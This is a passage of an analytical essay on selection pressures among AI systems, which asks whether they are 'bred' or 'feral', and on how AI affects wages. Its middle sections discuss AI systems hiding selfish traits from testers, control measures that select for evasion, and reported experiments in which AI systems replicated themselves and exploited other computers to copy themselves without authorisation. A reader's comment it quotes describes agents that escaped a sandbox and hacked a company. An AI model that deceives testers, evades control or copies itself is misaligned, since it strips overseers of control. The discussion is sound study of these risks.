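| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 | 25% | 0.788 |

With this uniform noise, the condition fails for every h above 1, so the proof no longer shows that the efficient equilibrium is unstable. If people destroyed every machine they caught, all the variants would die out. The slope formula explains this, because the argument needs the density at the edge to be below 1, and here it is 1/(2a) = 5. The argument works for uniform noise only if a is greater than 0.5, so accurate monitoring does protect people under this kind of noise.

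Errors with many small independent causes usually follow a bell curve, whose tails fade away, so the assumption is reasonable for many kinds of measurement. Rounding errors, however, are roughly uniform. The buyers in the model are certain that every machine is standard, so they ignore any reading that a standard machine could produce. Because a bell curve has no upper limit, that includes every reading, and they would accept even a machine that seemed to have made five copies.

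Buyers who knew that one machine in a million was faulty would be more suspicious. Suppose a regulator scrapped the copies of every machine with a reading above 1.095, with triangular noise and a = 0.1 as before. Machines with h of about 1.005 would get 99.5 per cent of their copies through, just enough to replace themselves. Machines with any other h, including 1 and 1.01, would leave slightly less than one descendant each. The economy could then stay at h = 1.005 indefinitely, and in the numerical example people would lose about half a per cent of their consumption. Somebody would have to impose this rule, because nearly all the machines scrapped under it would be ordinary and no single buyer would have a reason to follow it. The model has no audits or recalls, so prices are the only defence.

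### Copying, checking and starting again

Ely and Szentes suggest that a variant might arise from an error in uploading the software. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, almost certainly changes if the file does, so it would reveal such an error even if nobody understood the program. Buyers could also combine readings from machines with identical code. With triangular noise and a = 0.1, averaging about 150 readings would put a 1 per cent excess three standard errors above normal. The model requires machines to copy their software faithfully, which also makes variants easier to find.

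The paper also considers a looser kind of reproduction, in which AI systems help to train other AI systems. There would be no master copy to compare a new system with, so checksums would be useless. But a new system might not inherit the exact behaviour of the system that helped train it. If even one copy in 200 reverted to h = 1, the h = 1.01 variant in the triangular example would stop spreading. The theorem is therefore least secure for this kind of reproduction, which is also the most realistic kind for software.

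The model's only equilibria are the efficient one and the one with no consumption, so an economy full of h = 1.01 machines is not in equilibrium. Ely and Szentes show that variants can enter the efficient economy and that nothing can enter the one with no consumption, but they do not work out what happens in between or how quickly consumption falls.

The state with no consumption also looks less permanent if people can keep backups. Electricity is free in that state, so anyone who could install a saved copy of the standard program could make almost three units of goods per machine in the numerical example and sell them to a hungry population. The model excludes this by assuming that people can't choose which software to install, whereas Boudry and Friederich (2025) stress in *The Selfish Machine* that people with foresight do the selecting.

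The Marginal Revolution blog post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposed three other changes to an early draft. The first was to drop constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling all inputs doubles output, because rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. This would help less than it seems to, because costs that rise equally for all machines leave the variant's relative advantage intact. The second was to allow richer contracts between people and machines, instead of only letting people destroy the variants they detect. Payment can't influence the machines in this model because they have no preferences, though a warranty from the seller might help. The third was to let variants reproduce at the expense of other kinds of machine rather than of people. This is a more serious objection, because the model has only one kind of machine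 and one consumption good, so every extra copy must reduce human consumption.

### What human slowness has to do with it

The result doesn't depend on humans being slow. People in the model only own things, buy machines and decide how much electricity to supply, and the theorem would still hold if they did all this instantly. They can't observe the software clearly, and deciding faster from the same imprecise readings wouldn't help. Ely and Szentes say their model differs from Hendrycks's argument because machines in it assist humans in production and don't compete with them directly.

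The loss also differs from the one in Blume and Easley's theorem, where an owner is ruined because a rival earns or reinvests more. In this model, no owner gains at another's expense, and there are no workers to lose their jobs. People all lose their claims on output together, while still legally owning the whole economy. The model does not support the worry that firms with human managers will be too slow to survive, or the expectation that property will keep people safe from badly understood software.

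### When AI agents do the buying

In Ely and Szentes's model, people do the buying. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also consider agents that shop for people. An agent with an imperfect idea of what its owner wants will sometimes buy the wrong things, as people do. If many agents do this, prices may stop reflecting what people want, and firms that follow those prices will make the wrong goods.

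The effect on prices disappears if each buyer is too small to move the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero. If a thousand agents each misjudge demand by about 10 per cent in random directions, the total is off by only about 0.3 per cent. But if all thousand run the same program and overrate one brand by 10 per cent, adding more agents doesn't reduce the error. Hadfield and Koh expect copied agents may well make correlated mistakes. They also discuss a model in which distorted choices lower prices so much that consumers are better off, so an agent's mistakes don't always hurt its owner.

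Hadfield and Koh's survey covers institutions that Ely and Szentes leave out. Firms must register before they can sue or be sued, and Hadfield and Koh want some equivalent for AI agents. The law could tie each agent to an accountable person or company, or let agents own assets that a court could seize. But courts seldom hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or control, which may include much of what an agent does. Records of past conduct would help trading partners avoid agents that had broken contracts, if the agents couldn't erase or fake those records. Regulators could also license agents for particular kinds of work. A register showing which machines run the same program would make it possible to combine readings and recall a whole line of variants.

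Perrier identifies seven conditions under which the First Welfare Theorem would still hold in an economy of partly autonomous AI systems. Some are familiar, such as the requirement that no participant can set prices. Others concern AI directly. For example, it must be settled whose welfare counts, because an outcome that is efficient when only humans count may not be efficient when some machines count too, and vice versa. An agent that acts for a person must also either share that person's aims or operate under arrangements that correct for the difference.

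For this last problem, Perrier derives a limit on the damage. If an agent's score for any basket of goods is always within δ of what the basket is worth to the agent's owner, the owner loses at most 2δ. For example, if δ is 3, a basket worth 50 to the owner and one worth 44 might both score 47, so the agent could pick the worse basket and leave its owner 6 worse off.

Manipulation is harder to contain. A firm whose AI changes what people believe or want can sell its products cheaply and still leave customers worse off. Perrier treats this as an externality, a cost or benefit that falls outside the transaction and so has no price. Verification can also fail. For example, AI-generated certificates can make a fraudulent product look authentic, so that it sells at the same price as the real one. In Ely and Szentes's model, standard and variant machines have the same price for a similar reason.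 If one of the seven conditions fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that the market is efficient, though it still may be.

A small experiment shows how selection can erode a quality that nobody pays for. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave arithmetic problems to groups of twenty AI agents, all based on the same language model but with different written instructions. In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (a small chunk of text) in their output. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. After 25 rounds the average agent used 160 tokens instead of 309, and accuracy had fallen from 37 to 10 per cent. Surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". The agents never learned the payment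 rule, so they couldn't have planned to exploit it.

Selection worked much faster here than in the triangular example because the agents differed far more from one another. The experiment used a single language model and an artificial market, and the agents didn't copy themselves, so it doesn't test the main theorem. Accuracy fell because agents that wrote out fewer steps made more mistakes, and because the market paid them even for wrong answers. When Pilgrim and colleagues instead fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent.

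## The case that people choose which AI systems spread

In the arithmetic market, agents became careless or careful depending on what the experimenters paid for. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think people's choices similarly shape AI in general. In *The Selfish Machine*, they accept that AI systems undergo selection but doubt that it will make the systems selfish, because people do the selecting. They compare AI development to breeding domestic animals, which can favour obedience, and argue that the comparison holds even in a ruthless market.

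### Two senses of natural selection

Hendrycks expects competition to produce self-serving AI because software meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection. Dogs meet the same conditions. They differ in temperament, puppies inherit some of the difference, and temperament affects how many puppies a dog has. But breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from mating, so many breeds have become meek and obedient.

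Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. When he shows that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, the term covers every kind of selection, including a breeder's. When he predicts selfishness, he relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but they think the distinction greatly affects which traits spread.

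The usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. A domestic population that escapes and breeds on its own is feral. AI systems still count as domesticated, since developers decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed with other models.

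Domesticated animals aren't necessarily safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Those systems would be fully domesticated as long as the army decided which of them to copy.

### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that populations can be more or less Darwinian. Populations that meet Lewontin's conditions can differ along several dimensions, so some are clear cases of evolution and others are marginal. Most computer viruses, for example, are marginal because they multiply without mutating. Boudry and Friederich place AI development on some of these dimensions, and the way companies build and sell AI suggests where it belongs on the rest.

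| Dimension | Textbook Darwinian case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Plentiful random mutation and mixing of genes | Mostly deliberate changes by developers |
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Practically perfect for files |
| Size of changes | Small steps | Often large redesigns |
| Line of inheritance | From one or two parents | Developers borrow from rivals and from older systems |
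| Specialised reproduction | Only some cells, such as eggs and sperm, have descendants | Similar: developers build new versions from stored models, and copies in use rarely have descendants |
| Effect of small changes | Usually a small effect on success | Unclear; one altered instruction can matter a lot or not at all |
| Cause of success | The individual's own traits | Partly traits, partly price and marketing |
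| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, buyers and regulators |

Cells make at most about one uncorrected error for every 10 billion letters of DNA they copy. At that rate, a human genome of 3 billion letters would pick up at most about 0.3 errors per copy, which over many generations produces plenty of variation for natural selection to act on. A company copying an AI system can check the file for errors and discard a bad copy, so chance adds very little variation.

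Boudry and Friederich's argument depends mainly on who does the selecting. Even random variation can serve a breeder's purposes, as when plant breeders use radiation to cause mutations and then keep only the plants they like. The other dimensions are less reassuring. For example, bacteria swap genes across lineages much as AI companies borrow one another's methods, and this is one way antibiotic resistance spreads.

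### Breeding under competition

Competition may prevent AI companies from being as patient as a dog breeder. Hendrycks expects it to push developers toward systems that are more autonomous and harder to understand, whatever the developers would prefer. Boudry and Friederich respond with the examples of aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and a disaster can ruin a company. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear energy now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although critics once predicted that competition would make reactors less safe.

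These cases show that competition doesn't have to erode safety. But both industries have advantages that AI often lacks. A passenger who picks an unsafe airline risks her own life, whereas if a company's AI marketing agent quietly breaks the law, most of the harm falls on other people. Engineers also know how reactors fail, so regulators can focus on specific dangers such as a loss of coolant.

Boudry and Friederich concede that general-purpose AI could fail in many more ways, and that its developers don't fully understand how it works. But they point out that farmers bred plants and animals for millennia without understanding heredity. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again. However, people soon notice when a potato is poisonous, while in Ely and Szentes's market small hidden differences between machines were enough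 to keep buyers from controlling which machines spread.

A capable system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide the traits they dislike. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would do this only if it already had selfish aims, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They are right about the origin of selfishness, but testing can still change which kind survives. Suppose 20 systems are openly selfish and 2 hide their selfishness, and tests catch 95 per cent of the open ones and half of the hidden ones. The tests remove 20 of the 22 systems and leave one of each kind, so the share that hide their selfishness rises from one in eleven to one in two.

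If developers built each new version from the survivors, the trend could continue for generations. Boudry and Friederich think this would require developers to miss the trend at every stage, and know of no compelling reason to expect that.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry are less confident that people will stay in control. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist. Their paper appeared in *PNAS* in April 2026, and The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces its abstract. By evolvable AI they mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment without anyone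 setting the criteria.

Since the 1960s, researchers have bred solutions to problems using genetic algorithms, which generate many candidates, keep the best and vary them again. In a program called Tierra, by contrast, digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared there without anyone designing them, followed by parasites that lived off the first ones. Tierra's organisms posed no danger because they were confined to a closed system.

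Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current methods are moving toward the ecosystem kind. Their most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Successive versions also get better at rewriting themselves. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people wrote the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving programming exercises. An agent that fails these tests has few descendants, so people still act as the breeders.

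A system would leave the breeder scenario only if it copied itself without permission, its copies inherited changes, and their success depended on something other than human approval. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that publicly downloadable models already bring this closer, because anyone can copy and alter them cheaply. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds attention, and criminals for skill at carrying out attacks.

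Boudry replies that selection by many people without a central plan is still breeding. Thousands of farmers, each with their own preferences, produced the crop varieties of the Middle Ages this way. A variety of selectors may even make it less likely that AI systems all develop in the same dangerous direction. He adds that when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive, the harm came from their pursuit of profit and not from blind evolution. This defends the distinction between breeding and blind selection but makes it less reassuring, since smokers died of a product that people had carefully selected.

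The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that farmers chose traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which hardly affected how easy an animal was to control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so its docility is weak evidence about an agent that can write software, spend money and log in to other computers.

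### When control is imperfect

A partial defence against something that evolves can make the problem worse. Antibiotics kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect that any control over AI that is less than fully effective will likewise select for systems that can get around it. They therefore call for absolute and complete centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems in a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

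The pressure to evade control matters only if the systems that survive can reproduce. In a breeder scenario, a system that evades a safety test leaves descendants only if a developer builds on it, but a program that copies itself can spread without a developer. How people apply control also affects how fast resistance spreads. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* describes a widely held view in agriculture that farmers can slow resistance by containing pests rather than trying to eradicate them. Its analysis of medical treatment finds that containment works better than eradication in some situations and worse in others. Containing feral AI would mean deliberately leaving some of it running, which few governments would accept.

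Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to stamp out, and thinks some will probably escape eventually, by accident or through malice. His argument depends on people keeping control of reproduction. A long history of domestication doesn't rule out escape either. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, notes that domestication can make organisms less fit for life in the wild, but some have established themselves there.

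Boudry doubts that an escape would be a catastrophe. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades without a lasting winner, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. But the comparison with parasites is weaker than it looks. A parasite dies if it kills every host, but the hosts of feral software would be computers, and it would depend on people only for as long as those computers did.

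### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which *PNAS* published with a reply in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but said the authors overstated how close it was.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, policy should address the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They also doubt that developers can see enough to select safe systems. As systems grow more complex, developers can judge them only by their behaviour, and a limited number of tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, for example, has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 10,000 trials.

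Müller and colleagues' most concrete evidence comes from two experiments on copying. In one, from 2025, AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to. In the other, from 2026, systems exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say that they could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

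Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that caution also does harm. Opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels, whose pollution killed tens of thousands of people. He grants that judging systems by their behaviour carries some risk, but repeats that animal breeders have always worked this way. On deception, he argues that a moth with misleading wing markings leaves more offspring if it fools predators, whereas how far a deployed language model spreads doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

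That last claim fits badly with his earlier essay, where he wrote that AI companies retrain models that deceive people, which makes deceptive models less likely to spread. But companies can only respond this way to deception they notice. A model that fools its testers stays in use, and its developers may build on it. Boudry has a better case on timing, because nobody in the exchange describes a population of AI systems that has evolved outside human control. He also supports the authors' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

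### Signs of losing control over copying

A ban needs some way to tell when a system is starting to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
- The copies inherit its instructions, memories, tools or code.
- Something introduces variation, such as rewriting or retraining.
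- Some variants do better than others, whether at earning money or at avoiding removal.
- It has access to outside resources such as cloud computing.

Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, as breeders keep pedigrees. They would also forbid systems from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision.

These checks show whether a system could evolve. The clearest evidence that people were losing control would be unauthorised running copies that multiplied faster than defenders removed them. If each copy makes a new one every four days and defenders find it after three days on average, it leaves 0.75 copies and the population shrinks. A variant that stays hidden for six days leaves 1.5 and spreads. It would be more worrying still if inherited changes that no person had made were making later copies harder to remove, because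 removal would then be selecting for evasion.

If only the developer runs a model, investigators could compare the copies they find with the developer's records. Nobody has a full count of the copies of a downloadable model, so investigators would have to look for copies running on hijacked computers or on accounts with no human owner.

An escape alone is weaker evidence that people have lost control of which AI systems spread. In a comment on *What Does AI Want?*, a reader describes how AI agents built on OpenAI models escaped from an isolated computing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents reportedly moved their control system from one public service to another over a weekend without human help, and the reader concludes that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI collapsed. The attack is alarming because it shows that developers can lose control of what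 their agents do. To show that developers had also lost control of the agents' reproduction, investigators would need to find copies that survived the clean-up and kept multiplying.

### What obedience leaves untouched

Even perfect domestication would not save the claims handlers' jobs. They may lose them sooner to an obedient agent than to one the company can't trust, because the company would need more staff to watch over the latter. Boudry and Friederich address the fear of selfish machines, and their argument does not rule out displacement. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* highlights a similar point in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people can lose control step by step even if AI systems do what their designers intend.

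Selection by intelligent agents protects people only if those agents are people or act on people's behalf. Boudry and Friederich say that advanced AI systems which planned their own improvement would not be evolving blindly, because they would choose their successors with foresight. That may be true, but the successors would then suit the AI systems' purposes. A milder version of this problem could arise in ordinary business if firms let AI agents decide which other AI systems to buy.

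Even where people choose which AI systems spread, some people's preferences count for more than others'. The company that employs the claims agent decides what it wants from the agent, and the insurers decide whether to pay for it. A claims handler who has lost her wage has less to spend, so her preferences count for less.

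## The case that humans keep paid work

There are three reasons to expect that a claims handler who loses her job to software would find other work, though none guarantees that it would pay enough to live on. First, even if AI systems became better than people at everything, comparative advantage would give people something to sell where the AI's lead over them is smallest. Second, there may be some tasks that machines still can't do. Third, some customers may insist on a human even when a machine would do the job just as well.

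### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose an AI system can write ten reports in an hour or, by controlling a robot, make four care visits. A person can write one report or make one visit in the same time, so the AI is better at both. But the AI gives up 2.5 reports for each visit it makes, while the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in visits.

If she specialises in visits, each one frees a quarter of an AI-hour for reports. Her customers gain as long as she charges less than the AI's cost per visit, which is $2 divided by four, or $0.50. She can therefore earn at most $0.50 an hour from visits, compared with $0.20 from writing reports. If her food, shelter and other necessities cost $3 for every hour she works, she can't live on her wage.

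If an AI-hour cost $20, she could earn at most $5 an hour, which is enough to live on. The break-even price is $12 per AI-hour, below which her wage would no longer cover her living costs. She is equally skilled and worth trading with in every case, so whether she can live on her wage depends only on the price of AI work.

Even the trade is certain only if hiring a person costs nothing beyond her wage, but somebody has to schedule her visits and pay for her mistakes. If that costs $0.60 an hour, nobody will hire her when an AI-hour costs $2, though the same expense would hardly matter if an AI-hour cost $20.

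Comparative advantage can keep people in paid work only if AI work stays expensive. It might, because a computer being used for care visits can't design medicines at the same time. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses a common comparison of people in an AI-run economy to ants. Some argue that a superior intelligence could still gain from trading with the ants, since its own time has other uses. The more valuable those uses are, the more it would pay others to do small jobs. But companies can build more computers, which tends to make each hour of AI work cheaper.

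### Tasks that only people can do

The AI's costs would not limit wages in this way if machines couldn't do the work at all. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines how much work of that kind there would have to be. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) The paper breaks all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In the paper's model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, which rises each year. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of one holds back total output, much as a missing part holds up a car factory.

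Automation then raises wages by making the automated tasks cheap and plentiful, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also lowers wages by crowding the same number of workers into fewer tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, machines are ten times as plentiful as workers and tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Under their formula, the wage is almost seven times its original level when machines can do 83 per cent of tasks, but falls back to its original level by the time they can do 91 per cent.

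People still have 9 per cent of the tasks to themselves at that point. Their pay falls because there are more than enough workers for those tasks, so some have to compete with machines. In general, wages stay above the machines' earnings only while people's share of the tasks is larger than their share of all workers and machines combined, which is one in eleven in this example. Building more machines makes workers relatively scarcer, so wages depend on how fast investment adds machines compared with how fast tasks are automated.

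Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race, and a fifth in which a scarce resource such as land or minerals earns a tenth of all income.

| Scenario | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, by about 2 per cent a year | Falls slightly |
| Machines can do every task after 20 years | Rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete | Falls towards zero |
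| Machines can do every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Falls towards zero |
| A burst of automation, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | Drops, then stops falling |
| The first scenario with a scarce resource | Peak after about 10 years, then decline | Falls to a low level |

Fast automation can therefore ruin wages even if machines never learn to do everything, a point that *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also makes in its summary of the scenarios. With the values in the simulations, the danger line works out at 18 per cent. If machines take over more than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages eventually collapse. Below 9 per cent, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between the two, wages grow more slowly than output, so the labour share heads towards zero. (The March 2024 version of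 the paper has it approaching one in this range, which must be a slip.)

The fifth scenario is the most worrying for anyone who expects hard tasks to protect workers. Automation is slow and there is an endless supply of tasks that only people can do, but workers still stop being scarce after about 25 years because the fixed resource limits how many machines the economy can usefully build. Korinek and Suh also find that if AI speeds up research, technical progress can raise wages again even after a collapse. They think both effects are likely but don't combine them in one model, so the paper doesn't show which would be stronger.

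These averages also don't show differences between workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers vary in skill, a shrinking group who can still do the hardest tasks earn more and more, while everyone else earns only what a machine would cost for the same work. A former claims handler would benefit from the higher pay only if she could do those tasks.

### When AI can do everything

Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic. His paper *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Under these assumptions, people can't rely on some tasks being too hard for AI. Restrepo then asks which work people would still do.

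Restrepo's answer depends on the difference between bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests that the arts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and academic economics may be supplementary.

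AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. If only people made care visits, for example, and the economy couldn't grow without more of them, the price of a visit would rise until it was profitable to move computers into care. People could keep making visits alongside the machines. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory of trade doesn't require the two sides to do different work, because a large enough trading partner produces both goods and its costs determine their prices.

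Wages therefore settle at the value of the compute that a worker saves. The $0.50 ceiling is an example, since each visit saves a quarter of an AI-hour that costs $2. Supplementary work pays less than the cost of the compute needed to replace it, because otherwise a computer would already be doing it. So people may keep jobs in hotels and theatres indefinitely, but they would not share in economic growth. As compute grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

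Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers, so the computers are equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. Until then, his formula would allow a labour share above a half even if AI could do every job. But he also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, and the labour share would then be negligible.

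He nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AGI and work as they used to. If that produced more than their current jobs, a competitive market would already have moved them there.

This is compatible with the collapsing wages in Korinek and Suh's scenarios because the two papers use different baselines. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which people have no computers to work with, while Korinek and Suh start from today's wages, which are higher because workers have machines. In their model, too, the wage after full automation equals what people would earn with no machines at all. With the values in their simulations, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, while the rent on a unit of machinery rises from about 0.16 to 0.5. People in a zone without AGI would have to pay that higher rent for their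 tractors and sewing machines, so they couldn't simply carry on as before.

However, the care worker's $0.50 may buy more than it seems to. She could write one report in an hour on her own, but an hour of visits now buys 2.5 reports. If AI made food and housing cheaper to the same degree, her $3 of necessities would cost less too. She goes hungry only if something she needs stays expensive, most obviously land or energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for such resources, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

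He also describes two ways this economy could arise. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and software limits automation, firms automate a task as soon as the software works, and pay can drop suddenly. Pay may rise when firms automate one of a worker's tasks, but it always falls when they automate the last one, because she has no other task to move to.

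The title of Restrepo's paper refers to whether the economy needs human workers, not to how much they earn. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in Restrepo's AGI economy nobody would miss them. People could therefore keep their jobs but lose the influence that being able to strike gives them.

### Leaving one by one or all at once

Task models mostly leave out firms, where most people work. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, explains why people might keep their jobs after AI overtakes the average worker. In its main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. Because a product needs both skills, each has a combined score of only 1.8 when working alone, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers scores 5. An AI system that scores 3 at both skills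 would outperform either worker alone but not the team.

The example also includes a measure of coordination, or how well workers cooperate as a firm grows. Meetings and misunderstandings limit a team of coders and writers to about six people. AI copies might eventually avoid these problems by sharing everything they know, though they don't yet. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks because they lost information or worked at cross purposes.

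When AI that matches the average person arrives in this economy, all 14 workers keep their jobs, but the specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90. What happens as AI improves further depends on which of its abilities improves. In one simulation its skills at coding and writing rise slightly, from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI cuts its specialists a little at a time, from 4.58 to none. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

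In the other simulation, AI gets better at coordination instead. At first all twelve specialists have work, but once AI coordination passes about 0.85, firms run entirely by AI can undercut human-only firms, and all twelve jobs disappear at once. Employment figures would show gradual losses inside mixed firms while there was still time to respond, but not a coming collapse of human-only firms, because employment holds steady until those firms become uncompetitive.

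Both simulations assume that people won't work for less than 1, which is also the cost of running one AI copy. Elsewhere in the paper the minimum is 0.25, and there the specialists still find work in a small market alongside AI that outperforms every human at everything, though the coordinators, who did the managing, do not. Imas and colleagues stress that this describes AI just past the human level, and that they haven't considered what happens as it improves further. The numbers are also not forecasts. But the contrast between 1 and 0.25 raises the care worker's problem again, because people who need $3 to live can't accept $0.50, however willing they are to work.

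### Customers who want a human

When a customer wants a person, and not just what the person produces, no amount of compute can replace the worker, so the cost of AI no longer limits her pay. If people always spent 5 per cent of total income on services from other humans, total pay for those services would grow as fast as the economy, and the labour share could never fall below 5 per cent.

Korinek and Suh discuss the possibility that society reserves some "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge or lawmaker, for people even though machines could do them. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages rising. But they think the jobs could still disappear. If AI judges were clearly fairer, it might become hard to defend leaving verdicts to people, and a robot priest might become so convincing that nobody could tell it from a human. Restrepo is also sceptical. He asks whether anyone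 would insist on a human therapist if an AI system worked as well as the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in computer games, with real buyers, to test the hopes that people have better taste than AI and that customers will pay extra for a human designer. Their three studies had 1,025 participants, all in the United States.

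In Study 1, 296 people each designed three games with the help of an AI coding agent. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks or a paddle and ball, and had three rounds of instructions to improve it, playing the latest version between rounds. For the rival games, a language model wrote a single set of instructions, which the same coding agent carried out. The AI couldn't play or revise its game, so the contest favoured the people.

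The same participants, now acting as customers, each stated the most they would pay to play someone else's game for at least a minute instead of the plain original. The computer then drew a random price between $0 and $1, and anyone who had stated a higher amount paid the random price and got the game. This rule gives people no reason to lie about what a game is worth to them. On average, they would pay $0.37 for a game that a person had designed with AI and $0.47 for one that AI had designed alone.

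Professionals did better than amateurs, but customers still preferred the AI's games. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators for Study 2, then offered the games to 549 new customers in Study 3. The customers were willing to pay 0.16 standard deviations less for the professionals' games than for the AI's, about half the gap in Study 1. They also rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. There was also no group of outstanding human designers who beat the AI's best work.

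The explanation may be that the AI can produce ideas with almost no effort. Its instructions averaged 235 words a game, compared with 89 for the professionals and 60 for the amateurs. The designers hadn't expected to lose. Before they saw the AI at work, amateurs predicted that customers would pay 9 cents more for their own games than for the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. They changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

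Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether customers valued human involvement for its own sake by telling some of them who had designed each game and leaving the others to guess. Those who guessed could not tell the difference, giving the AI's games a 59 per cent chance of having a human designer and the human games 58 per cent. Across the studies, the AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than the human games when customers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

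Buyers who knew whether a person or an AI had designed a game showed no sign of paying more for a human designer. They may still have had a modest preference for one, because the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents either way on the change in the AI's lead from 6.8 to 6.0 cents. But any such preference was too weak to close the gap, since AI games still sold for more when their labels said that no person had designed them.

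The market was also very narrow. Its only products were games that people designed in minutes and played for about a minute, and the customers never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann think that familiarity between a maker and a buyer might create a preference that a label can't, and they are unsure whether their findings extend to star musicians and novelists. An AI agent also wrote the code for every game, so a person's part in a "human-designed" game was to give the instructions, which is a different kind of involvement from making a pot by hand.

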